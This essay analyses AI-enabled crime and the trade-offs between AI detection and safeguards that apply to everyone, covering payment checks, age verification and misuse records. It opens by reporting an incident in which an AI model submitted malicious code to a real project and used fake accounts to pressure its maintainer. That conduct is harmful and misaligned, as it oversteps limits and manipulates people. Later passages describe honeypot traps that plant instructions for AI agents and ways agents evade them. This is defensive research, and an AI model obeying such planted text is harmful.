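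The third incident happened during a test by the UK AI Security Institute in July 2026. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had internet access, and the testers had switched off its cybersecurity safeguards. According to the institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted.

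The maintainer of a software project sees a proposed change and several strangers who want it accepted. If two established maintainers must approve each change, the strangers' opinions don't count, however many accounts they have. The project can also run new code on an isolated computer before releasing it.

A very similar attack happened in 2024 to XZ Utils, a compression tool that many Linux systems use. Someone calling themselves Jia Tan made helpful contributions for about two years, while apparently fake accounts pressed the maintainer to accept more help. Jia Tan became a maintainer and added a backdoor. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, discovered it after noticing that logins took about half a second longer than usual. Nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan was, but Freund didn't need to know that to find the backdoor. The case does show a weakness in the approval rule, because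 Jia Tan, as a maintainer, could have been one of the two approvers.

### Replacing weak cryptography early

Computers use cryptography to protect messages, check software updates and verify each other's identity, so a weakness in it can undermine several of these controls at once. On 5 December 2026, the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* announced that each company's unreleased models had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government first and are withholding the methods. They don't see an immediate threat to the public.

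The weaknesses don't affect the newer US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which mathematicians developed to resist quantum computers. Both companies plan to finish moving to these standards in the first half of 2027, earlier than they had intended. The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) reports that the US National Security Agency has urged the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" the same switch.

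An organisation that switches is safer from these weaknesses whether a company, a foreign government or a criminal's AI agent finds them next. Keeping the methods secret may not work for long, because two companies found weaknesses separately. Switching can't protect encrypted messages that someone has already copied and stored, which is a reason to switch before the first attack.

The new standards carry some risk too. In November, Anthropic published a new attack on mathematical problems related to those the standards rely on. A panel of cryptographers concluded in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the attack doesn't break the standards. The panel expects the attack to improve, but still recommends switching to them. During the switch, an organisation can protect each connection with an old and a new method at once, so that an attacker has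 to break both.

### Should defenders fight AI with AI?

Some researchers think controls like these won't be enough without AI systems built for defence. Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) argue in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* that security has long relied on a shortage of skilled attackers. A gang wouldn't spend months getting through several layers of protection at a small dental practice, but AI agents can try thousands of such targets and make money even if most attempts fail.

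Some common network security defences fail the scale test, including relying on a program being too obscure for anyone to have attacked it, or on layers that are merely tedious to get through. Zhuo and colleagues want defenders to build AI agents that can attack, keep them in closed and audited test environments, and use what those agents find to train others that only defend. Mozilla's experience supports part of this argument, since AI found hundreds of flaws that years of other testing had missed.

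In *To defend against malicious AI*, Nouri (2025) calls for a "digital immune system" of models that learn what normal activity looks like and respond to anything unusual before people notice it. This would help with attacks that unfold in seconds. On a power grid, for example, such a model could detect an abnormal voltage before it damaged equipment.

Most of these proposals are compatible with actor-neutral defence, except traps aimed specifically at AI attackers. Nouri's model would respond to the voltage whether a person or an AI had caused it, and repairing a flaw that a defender's AI finds closes it to every attacker. The main choice is how much a defensive AI should be able to do by itself. If it wrongly disconnects a hospital's records server, doctors lose access to patients' histories, and an attacker who learns what triggers the disconnection could cause it deliberately. It is safer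 to let the AI isolate a single receptionist's computer immediately but require it to ask a person before shutting down anything that patients depend on.

Smaller organisations may not be able to run either kind of system. Rescorla would prioritise critical services, such as hospitals and water supplies, and widely used open-source software that has no large company behind it. He thinks governments could help by identifying the most important systems and paying for some of the work. Repairing one widely used program can protect thousands of organisations that will never have a security team, provided they install the update.

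## When is it still worth knowing that AI was involved?

AI attribution is worth paying for only if the answer changes what someone does, and only if the change is worth more than the cost of finding out and of sometimes being wrong:

value of knowing = benefit of better decisions − cost of finding out − cost of mistakes

Suppose that calling back about a payment request costs a company £5 in staff time. A fraudulent request for a small payment costs it £3,000 on average, so a call pays for itself if the chance of fraud is above 5/3,000, or about 0.17%. Only about 0.04% of small requests are fraudulent, so the company normally pays them without calling. If an AI-voice detector flags one and the chance rises to 1%, the company should call. But it should call about a £240,000 request whatever the detector finds, so even a free and perfect detector would not improve that decision.

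### AI companies' own records

An AI company already knows its customers are using AI, so it only has to detect misuse, and it can respond in ways nobody else can, such as closing the account or retraining the model.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI developers, describes several automated checks. Filters and classifiers screen requests and answers, and probes look for warning signs in the model's internal activity. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page, leads also come from partners and public sources, and investigators then review what the customer was doing. Developers can ban a customer, but Clifford's *Preventing AI Misuse* also lists warnings and temporary limits on access.

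These records reveal parts of an attack that the victim never sees. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. About 69% had used Claude to develop tools such as malware, while only 6.5% had used it to move between computers inside a victim's network. A hospital that looked for signs of AI in its own network traffic would miss most of this activity.

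Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. The share with a medium score or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second, although they acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. They chose banned accounts with enough detail to classify, so the figures don't measure how common AI-assisted hacking is. But the analysis led Anthropic to start developing ways to detect how much attackers let AI do by itself. This was what distinguished the espionage group Anthropic exposed in November 2025, which scored 100 while using about as many techniques as some medium-risk accounts.

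Companies also publish some of their cases. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026 across seven kinds of harm, including fraud, influence operations and biological misuse. It describes the cases as notable rather than typical. In one, a group that Anthropic links to Russian espionage used AI agents to check whether security products recognised its malware and to rebuild the malware if they did. This gives other organisations another reason not to rely on recognising known malware.

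OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes an influence operation whose members asked ChatGPT to edit their internal work reports. A social network would have seen only their posts.

Each company still sees only part of an operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may use different companies' models at different stages. A romance scam in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) used both an automated chatbot and people typing prompts into ChatGPT. OpenAI banned the accounts, but the ban wouldn't have stopped the chatbot if it ran on another company's model.

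Bans are also vulnerable to Sybil attacks, in which one actor uses many fake accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers and train their own models on them. The accounts exchanged more than 16 million messages with Claude, or roughly 670 each. Records can also point to the wrong customer. In another of Anthropic's cases, an attacker used an access key stolen from one victim to attack other organisations for about three weeks.

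The largest gap is the private use of open models, which leaves no records with any AI company. As companies get better at catching misuse, more criminals may switch to open models, so companies could report fewer cases even as misuse grows.

### Traps for AI attackers

A honeypot is a decoy computer that researchers leave open to attack. In *LLM Agent Honeypot*, Reworr and Volkov (2024) hid instructions in theirs that ordinary hacking programs couldn't understand but a language model might obey. A person could obey them too, so the researchers also measured response times. Their own test agents usually replied within 1.7 seconds, while people needed several seconds to read and type.

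In about three months, the honeypots recorded more than eight million hacking attempts. Eight of them looked like they might have come from AI agents, though one of those was slow enough that it probably came from a person. When agents are this rare, a test that wrongly flags one ordinary attack in a million produces about as many false alarms as correct ones. AI agents are probably much more common now, but these counts are almost two years old and can't show by how much.

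The owner of a honeypot rarely needs to know whether a visitor is an AI. No honest customer has a reason to log in, so the owner can treat every visitor as hostile. Knowing matters more if the owner responds with something that works only on AI, such as false information that sends an agent in circles. *AgentTrap* (2026) tested this kind of deception on eight publicly available hacking agents. It also tried to trick the agents into revealing their operators' access keys, and succeeded much more often with lighter "Flash" models than with more capable "Pro" ones. Such traps may therefore be least useful against the most dangerous attackers.

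A newer trap tries to identify the particular model. Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026), in *Say Shibboleth*, built decoy services that offer something an attacker wants, such as passwords, but first ask for information:

1. The service asks the agent to name the model it runs on, as if this were a routine part of connecting.
2. It asks for some writing, such as a note explaining a proposed change to the system.
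3. If the agent gives a plausible model name, the researchers accept it.
4. If not, they compare the writing with samples from known models.

In laboratory tests with 15 models, this approach identified the right model about 90% of the time, mostly because agents gave the correct name. Going by writing style alone was right only 36% to 54% of the time, and it would misidentify a new model because it always picks a known one. The writing still provided useful clues when the researchers told agents to give a false name.

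Knowing which model an attacker used can help a victim find the person responsible. If the attacker used Claude, for example, the victim can ask Anthropic to search its records and close the account. If the attacker ran an open model privately, there may be no company to ask.

The advantage probably won't last long. Developers now train models to resist hidden instructions, which weakens traps like Reworr and Volkov's. Pasquini and colleagues cite a hacking agent that identified open-source honeypots 97% of the time when its prompt included a list of clues and 19% of the time without it. An attacker can add such a list in minutes. Pasquini and colleagues call deception a "depreciating asset" and use AI to design and test new traps, so anyone who relies on these traps should expect to keep replacing them.

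### Measuring AI's share of crime

A government choosing between restricting AI models and improving general fraud controls would benefit from knowing how much crime AI adds, but the available counts are a poor guide.

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026) classes a complaint as "AI related" if it refers to AI. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reports that the FBI thinks its count could be too low. But the count can also be too high, because a complaint about a fake fund that promised profits from an "AI trading bot" refers to AI even if people ran the whole scam by hand. Investment fraud makes up $632 million of the $893 million in AI-related losses, so such complaints could inflate the total a lot.

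| Type of crime | All complaints in 2025 | AI-related complaints | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 72,984 | 4,356 | 6.0% |
| Extortion | 89,129 | 1,764 | 2.0% |
| Government impersonation | 32,424 | 260 | 0.8% |
| Business email compromise | 24,768 | 135 | 0.5% |
| Ransomware | 3,611 | 16 | 0.4% |

Ransomware victims see locked files and a demand for money, with no sign of how the malware was written. The low figure for ransomware therefore doesn't show that gangs avoid AI.

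The totals also don't match. The FBI says each complaint has only one crime type, but the AI-related complaints listed by type add up to about 13,500, below the overall count of 22,364. The listed losses add up to about $799 million, below the overall figure of $893 million.

AI incident databases have a different problem, because they rely mainly on news and trade media, as *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) explains. An AI-written entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *AI-Driven Payment Fraud Causes Major Financial Losses in Europe*, attributes nearly €1.2 billion of payment fraud in 2024 to AI-powered schemes. It classes this as an AI incident because an article mentions large losses and fraudsters using AI. That may be a good reason to list the article, but it doesn't show that AI was involved in all the fraud.

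Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, point out that a raw count mixes three things:

recorded incidents = amount of AI use × harm per use × share of harm that gets reported

If AI use doubles and the share that gets reported rises by half, the number of reports triples even though each use is no more harmful. An entry can also cover one case or thousands. Mengesha and colleagues searched a database for conversations in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found two matching entries for 2024, covering two cases. The 12 entries for 2025 covered between 10,014 and 110,025 cases, apparently because a few described large groups of users.

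A government could get a better estimate by investigating a random sample of crimes. An imperfect detector would be good enough for this if its error rates were known, because researchers can correct a total even when they can't tell which individual results are wrong:

true share = (share flagged − false alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false alarm rate)

Suppose a detector flags 12% of a sample of recorded scam calls. If it catches 70% of cloned voices and wrongly flags 5% of human ones, the true share of clones is (0.12 − 0.05)/(0.70 − 0.05), or about 11%. If it wrongly flags 10% of human voices instead, the share is only about 3%. Researchers would therefore have to measure the detector's error rates on the same kind of recording.

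### Responsibility and intimate images

A court may not need to know whether a fraudster used AI to clone a voice or imitated it themselves. AI involvement matters more when the AI did something its user hadn't asked for. *A Criminology of Machines* (2025) discusses earlier research on whether the person or the AI agent is the true perpetrator of such a crime.

Suppose a shop tells an agent to collect competitors' public prices, and the agent breaks into a competitor's database. To decide who is responsible, a court needs to know what the shop asked for, what access it gave the agent, and whether the developer knew the agent might do this. A detector could show only that an AI was involved. Logs of instructions and permissions are more useful, and they would help in the same way if the shop had hired a person.

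Courts may also need to know whether AI was involved to judge whether evidence is genuine. If a defendant says that a recorded confession is a deepfake, the court has to consider whether AI generated it, though it should also consider where the recording came from and who witnessed the confession.

The US TAKE IT DOWN Act, signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, whether the images are real or realistic digital forgeries. Since May 2026, platforms have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. Because the Act covers both kinds of image, a moderator doesn't have to work out whether AI made the picture. Threatening to publish a forgery carries a shorter maximum sentence than threatening to publish a real image, but forgeries include images made with ordinary editing software, so this difference doesn't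 depend on whether AI was used.

The EU's AI Act instead targets the tool. Since 2 December 2026, it has banned AI "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photographs into sexual images of people who haven't consented. The ban also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material. A regulator can test an app without tracing a picture back to it.

| Case involving an adult who hasn't consented | TAKE IT DOWN Act | EU ban |
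|---|---|---|
| Someone posts a real intimate photograph of an ex-partner | Applies | Doesn't apply |
| Someone posts a realistic fake made by hand in a photo editor | Applies | Doesn't apply |
| Someone posts a realistic fake made with a nudification app | Applies to the post | Applies to the app |
| Someone makes a fake with the app and never shares it or threatens to | Doesn't apply | Applies to the app |
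| Someone posts a realistic fake made with an open model at home | Applies to the post | Hard to enforce |

The EU ban can prevent images that the American law would deal with only after someone published them or threatened to. But it doesn't help people whose real photographs are shared. A separate 2024 EU directive covers that case by requiring member states to criminalise sharing both real and manipulated intimate images by June 2027.

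### Using detection to adjust a neutral control

A company can use a detector to decide when to add checks, while keeping a basic set of checks that doesn't depend on it. Suppose the company with the £5 call backs receives 100,000 payment requests by phone, 100 of them fraudulent. Of the frauds, 60 ask for large payments and 40 for small ones, and half of each group use a cloned voice. A tenth of honest requests are for large payments. The detector catches 90% of cloned voices and wrongly flags 2% of human ones. If every call back exposes the fraud, four possible rules give these results:

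| The company calls back about | Calls | Frauds stopped | Frauds stopped if criminals give up cloned voices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large requests | 10,050 | 60 | 60 |
| Flagged requests | 2,044 | 46 | 2 |
| Requests that are both large and flagged | 227 | 28 | 1 |
| Large requests, plus small ones that are flagged | 11,867 | 78 | 61 |

If only flagged requests get a call back, as in the middle two rows, criminals can get past the defence by speaking in their own voices. The last rule still stops all the large frauds, but only if the detector can add a check and never cancel one, so that a large request gets a call even when the voice sounds human.

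False alarms are still common under the last rule, and about 99% of the 1,817 extra calls are about honest requests. But each false alarm costs £5 and briefly delays the payment instead of refusing it. The extra calls cost about £9,100 in total and prevent about £55,000 of fraud.

A poor detector would change that result. Sukhdeve and colleagues tested a simple detector on compressed audio, and it missed 23.5% of cloned voices and wrongly flagged 23.5% of human ones. With those error rates, the company would make about 21,000 extra calls, which would cost £106,000 and prevent only £60,000 of fraud. It should then ignore the flags and keep calling back about large requests.

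## Who bears the cost of rules that apply to everyone?

The company that calls back about every large payment request stops 60 frauds, but it also makes 9,990 calls about honest requests. The main objection to actor-neutral safeguards is that they apply to everyone, and honest people far outnumber attackers. Most honest people may lose only a few minutes each, but together they may lose more than the fraud would have cost, and a few lose a great deal.

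### How many honest payments per fraud?

Frontier Economics estimates that UK customers made about 35,000 scam payments a month after the refund rule began. Suppose that:

- customers make 400 million payments a month in total
- banks' software picks out 70% of the scam payments, and the banks hold them for a day
- half of the victims change their minds during the hold, so it stops 12,250 scam payments

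The burden then depends on how often the software picks out an honest payment by mistake.

| | Holds 1% of honest payments | Holds 0.1% of honest payments |
|---|---|---|
| Honest payments delayed | 4 million | 400,000 |
| Scam payments stopped | 12,250 | 12,250 |
| Honest payments delayed for each scam payment stopped | 327 | 33 |
| Average cost of a delay at which the hold stops being worthwhile | £2 | £20 |

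The last row uses an average scam payment of about £650, derived from Frontier Economics' figures. Stopping 12,250 such payments would save about £8 million, or £2 for each of the 4 million delays. Most delays probably cost less than that, since a friend can wait a day for a share of a restaurant bill. But a house buyer whose deposit arrives late could lose the house.

### What British banks reported

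Nobody knows which column is closer to the truth. Payment firms told Frontier Economics that they had added warnings, questions, delays and freezes, and one said it had "frozen more payments than we've ever frozen before". But they didn't provide comparable figures for how many payments they held or how many of those were legitimate.

A rule that treats every attacker the same can still affect some customers more than others. The extra checks fall mainly on payments abroad, payments to cryptocurrency exchanges, accounts that may be moving stolen money, and customers who may be vulnerable. One firm said it concentrated on people who aren't very comfortable with technology and older people with large balances.

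Businesses were a particular concern because a held payment can delay wages, supplies or a property sale. Freezing a whole account can do more harm than holding one payment. A consumer organisation described a victim who could hardly leave home and relied on online banking.

Some weak evidence suggests that the overall burden is modest. The UK's financial ombudsman received relatively few complaints about delays, and the number of Faster Payments grew by 12% in the rule's first year. One firm said it held more payments at first, but later released them faster and stopped fewer genuine ones. However, many people who wait a day for a payment won't complain to an ombudsman, and the number of payments can grow while delays become more common.

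The most specific figure comes from one payment firm in Open Banking, which lets shops take payments directly from a customer's bank account. When the firm began asking customers to use a card reader the first time they paid a shop this way, the share who completed their payments fell by about ten percentage points. Some of those who didn't complete them may have paid by card instead, so the figure doesn't show how many sales the shops lost.

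### When people have to prove who they are

A delayed payment usually arrives eventually, but someone who can't pass an identity check may never get access to the service. Age checks provide the best recent evidence of the burdens such checks impose, because several governments now require websites to use them.

Ofcom's *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026) describes the first months of the UK's rules for pornography, social media and dating sites. Between July and December 2025, 32 services completed more than 69 million checks, 23 times as many as in the previous six months. On average, 57.8% of people passed a check that they were over 18, or over a higher age that some services use as a safety margin. The others include children and probably some adults who look young, but Ofcom can't tell how many later passed another check.

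An age check costs services a median of about £0.06. Losing visitors hurts websites more. Daily visits to about 21,000 adult sites fell by roughly a third, although part of the fall may be children staying away, as the law intended, or people using a virtual private network (VPN) to hide their location. Almost half of the pornography sites that children visited had no age checks.

Australia's ban on social media accounts for under-16s shows how a rule can inconvenience honest users while many of its targets get round it. The country's online safety regulator, eSafety (2026), reported that a substantial proportion of under-16s still had accounts, had opened new ones or had passed the age checks. In a later survey, eSafety found that the share with an account had fallen from 52.4% to 42.1% three months after the ban began in December 2025. Platforms may improve, and a check designed to stop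 fake accounts could be stricter than one designed to estimate age, but professional fraudsters will also try harder than most teenagers to get past it.

Rules that require official documents exclude people who don't have them. In January 2026, 25 US states had active age-check laws, and 16 of them explicitly called for government identification, according to *Adequately Tailoring Age Verification Regulations* (2026). Bellovin (2025), in *Privacy-Preserving Age Verification*, imagines Chris, an older person who doesn't drive and lives with an adult child in a rural part of the United States. Chris would have to find an old birth certificate, perhaps from another state, and then get a lift of 80 kilometres or more to the office that issues identity cards. Someone without their own smartphone or computer may also have nowhere safe to store a digital credential.

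Identity checks can also deter people who have the required documents but don't want to be identified. Suppose a city requires identity documents from everyone who comments on its planned bridge, to keep out 500 fake accounts. An engineer who works for the city and knows of a flaw in the design may stay silent, even if the website's operators promise never to publish her name. A dissident has more to fear, because the government may be able to demand the records.

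Criminals can also steal those records. In September 2026, a Russian-linked criminal marketplace was selling access to scans of more than 153 million American and Canadian driving licences. Smalley (2026), in *IDScan confirms breach after hackers offer 153 million driver's license scans*, reports that a journalist traced the scans to IDScan, a company that checks identity documents for banks and shops. IDScan confirmed a breach but not its size. The man in Amsterdam opened his bank accounts with stolen documents like these, so an identity check meant to prevent fraud can supply documents for more fraud.

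### Proving one fact and nothing else

Supporters of identity checks reply that a website doesn't need to know who someone is. A *zero-knowledge proof* is a cryptographic way to show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Bellovin describes a system similar to personhood credentials, but for facts such as age. An identity provider checks a person's documents and issues a main credential. The person uses it to get secondary credentials, each carrying a fact such as "over 18". A website that accepts a secondary credential can't link it to the person or to their visits elsewhere.

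The EU plans to offer a free app for proving age without revealing identity, according to CNA's *How the EU's age-verification app for children would work* (2026). This kind of proof would protect the engineer much better than a copy of her passport would.

The mathematics doesn't help Chris, who still needs documents to get the main credential. It also doesn't guarantee that each person gets only one credential. Bellovin once held both a personal and an official passport, and could have used each to get a separate credential.

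Lending a credential is harder to prevent. In Bellovin's system, anyone who shares the secret key of a secondary credential also gives away the key to the main one. That deters people only if the main credential gives access to something valuable, such as a bank account. But if one credential controls access to banking, work and social media, a government that cancels it can shut a critic out of all three.

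A website can also see a visitor's network address, which may identify them even if the credential hides their identity. Bellovin therefore recommends that people obtain credentials through Tor, a network that conceals addresses. But *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (2026) warns that governments may want to block Tor and VPNs because people use them to get around age checks. Strict enforcement of age checks could therefore take away a tool that helps keep those checks private.

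The digital rights group EFF argues that zero-knowledge proofs don't solve the problems of age checks. The Age Verification Providers Association, whose members sell age checks, replies that EFF is criticising bad implementations, and that a well-designed system can stop both issuers and websites from tracking people. That is a fair answer on tracking, but it doesn't address the objection in Celi, Den Hartog and Haddadi's *The limits of zero-knowledge for age-verification* that systems built around central authorities may exclude people and give those authorities new power. A proof also can't stop a website from demanding more information than it needs, and EFF points out that few rules limit what websites may ask for in places without comprehensive privacy laws.

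### Honest people who use AI

Rules that apply to everyone can also remove a burden. Suppose a woman with severe arthritis uses an AI agent to buy concert tickets because typing hurts. A website that bans bots shuts her out, but one that limits each customer to six tickets treats her like any other fan. The same limit applies to a ticket tout who types every order by hand.

A café owner might have an agent compare prices from 40 suppliers each night and place the orders. Under a ban on bots, she would have to do this herself or hide the agent. If the suppliers instead accept a signed mandate, she can use the agent openly.

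Some apparently neutral limits are in effect bans on bots. A cap of 30 page views a minute doesn't affect someone who reads each page, but it stops an agent that is comparing prices. If the website's operator wants to prevent hoarding, it can cap purchases instead. If it wants to limit server costs, it can offer a data feed that is cheaper to run or charge heavy users.

Disabled people may need alternatives to checks that apply to everyone too. A deaf finance director can't answer a call to confirm a payment, so the company could let the director confirm it through a separate app. A researcher with a severe stammer may struggle to record a 20-minute talk, and the conference could accept a signed or captioned presentation instead.

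### The cost of false accusations

Rules that depend on knowing whether AI was involved also burden honest people, but the burden falls mainly on those whom a detector wrongly flags. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit of 969 papers submitted to NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. When a detector scored each paper as a whole, it gave 28.2% of them (about 273) the highest possible AI score. When it scored the same papers in 100-word passages, it confidently flagged 12.7% (about 123).

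Rules that allow some uses of AI are especially hard to enforce with AI detectors. Wang and colleagues describe a study of 50,156 peer reviews in which commercial detectors classed some reviews as entirely AI-generated even though the reviewers had used AI only to polish them, as the rules allowed.

Suppose the university that wrongly flags 500 of its 50,000 essays a year needs five hours to resolve each accusation. Students and staff then lose 2,500 hours, while asking for drafts of every essay, at two minutes each, would take about 1,700. With an error rate of 0.1% instead of 1%, the accusations would take only 250 hours, so the detector would take less time than the drafts. But this comparison counts only time, and an innocent student may also find it very hard to prove that she didn't use AI.

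Rules that apply to everyone can lead to false accusations too. A bank that freezes an account for moving stolen money is accusing the account holder of helping criminals, even if nobody mentions AI. What happens after a mistaken flag can matter more than the kind of rule that produced it.

### Making the burden smaller

A bank can begin with a light check and add a heavier one only if the answer is worrying. Suppose the banks in the first example ask all 4 million honest customers a question that takes 15 seconds, then hold only a tenth of their payments. The customers spend about 17,000 hours in total answering, but 3.6 million of them avoid waiting a day. The criminal may coach the victim to give reassuring answers, so the bank should also consider facts that the victim can't easily explain away, such as the payee's account having opened last week.

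Services can give accounts with a good record a higher limit. For example, a messaging service might raise an account's allowance from 20 messages an hour to 200 after three months without complaints. This spares most regular users the low limit, but honest newcomers still start with it, and criminals can buy old accounts. The service should therefore lower the limit again if an account's behaviour changes suddenly.

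Services can also save people from repeating an age check by keeping the result. Ofcom found that age checks peaked in August 2025 and then declined, probably because services kept the results. But Bellovin notes that an adult can pass the check once and then sell the login to a child.

People who fail a check by mistake need a way to appeal. Ofcom found that many services had no appeal process, and only six supplied figures on how many appeals succeeded. Appeals can also put users' personal data at risk. Techdirt's *Another Day, Another Age Verification Data Breach* (2025) reports that hackers obtained identity documents from a contractor for the chat service Discord. The documents came from users who had appealed decisions about their age. A service should accept more than one kind of proof and delete the documents as soon as it decides the appeal.

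Delays do the least harm when they apply only to actions that are hard to undo. A bank can let customers move money between their own savings accounts immediately and hold only a large first payment to a stranger. An employer can register its staff's accounts a week before payday, so the bank finishes its checks before the wages are due. A file service can hide a deleted file at once but wait 30 days before erasing it, a delay most users will never notice.

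Banks also need a reason to avoid unnecessary delays. They now refund many of the frauds they miss, but customers bear most of the harm when an honest payment is delayed. A regulator could publish how many honest payments each bank holds and for how long, or require banks to pay each affected customer a small amount in compensation. At £5 per delay, the less accurate system in the first example would cost banks £20 million a month to prevent £8 million of fraud, so they would have to improve it or switch it off. They would keep the more accurate system, which would cost them £2 million a month.
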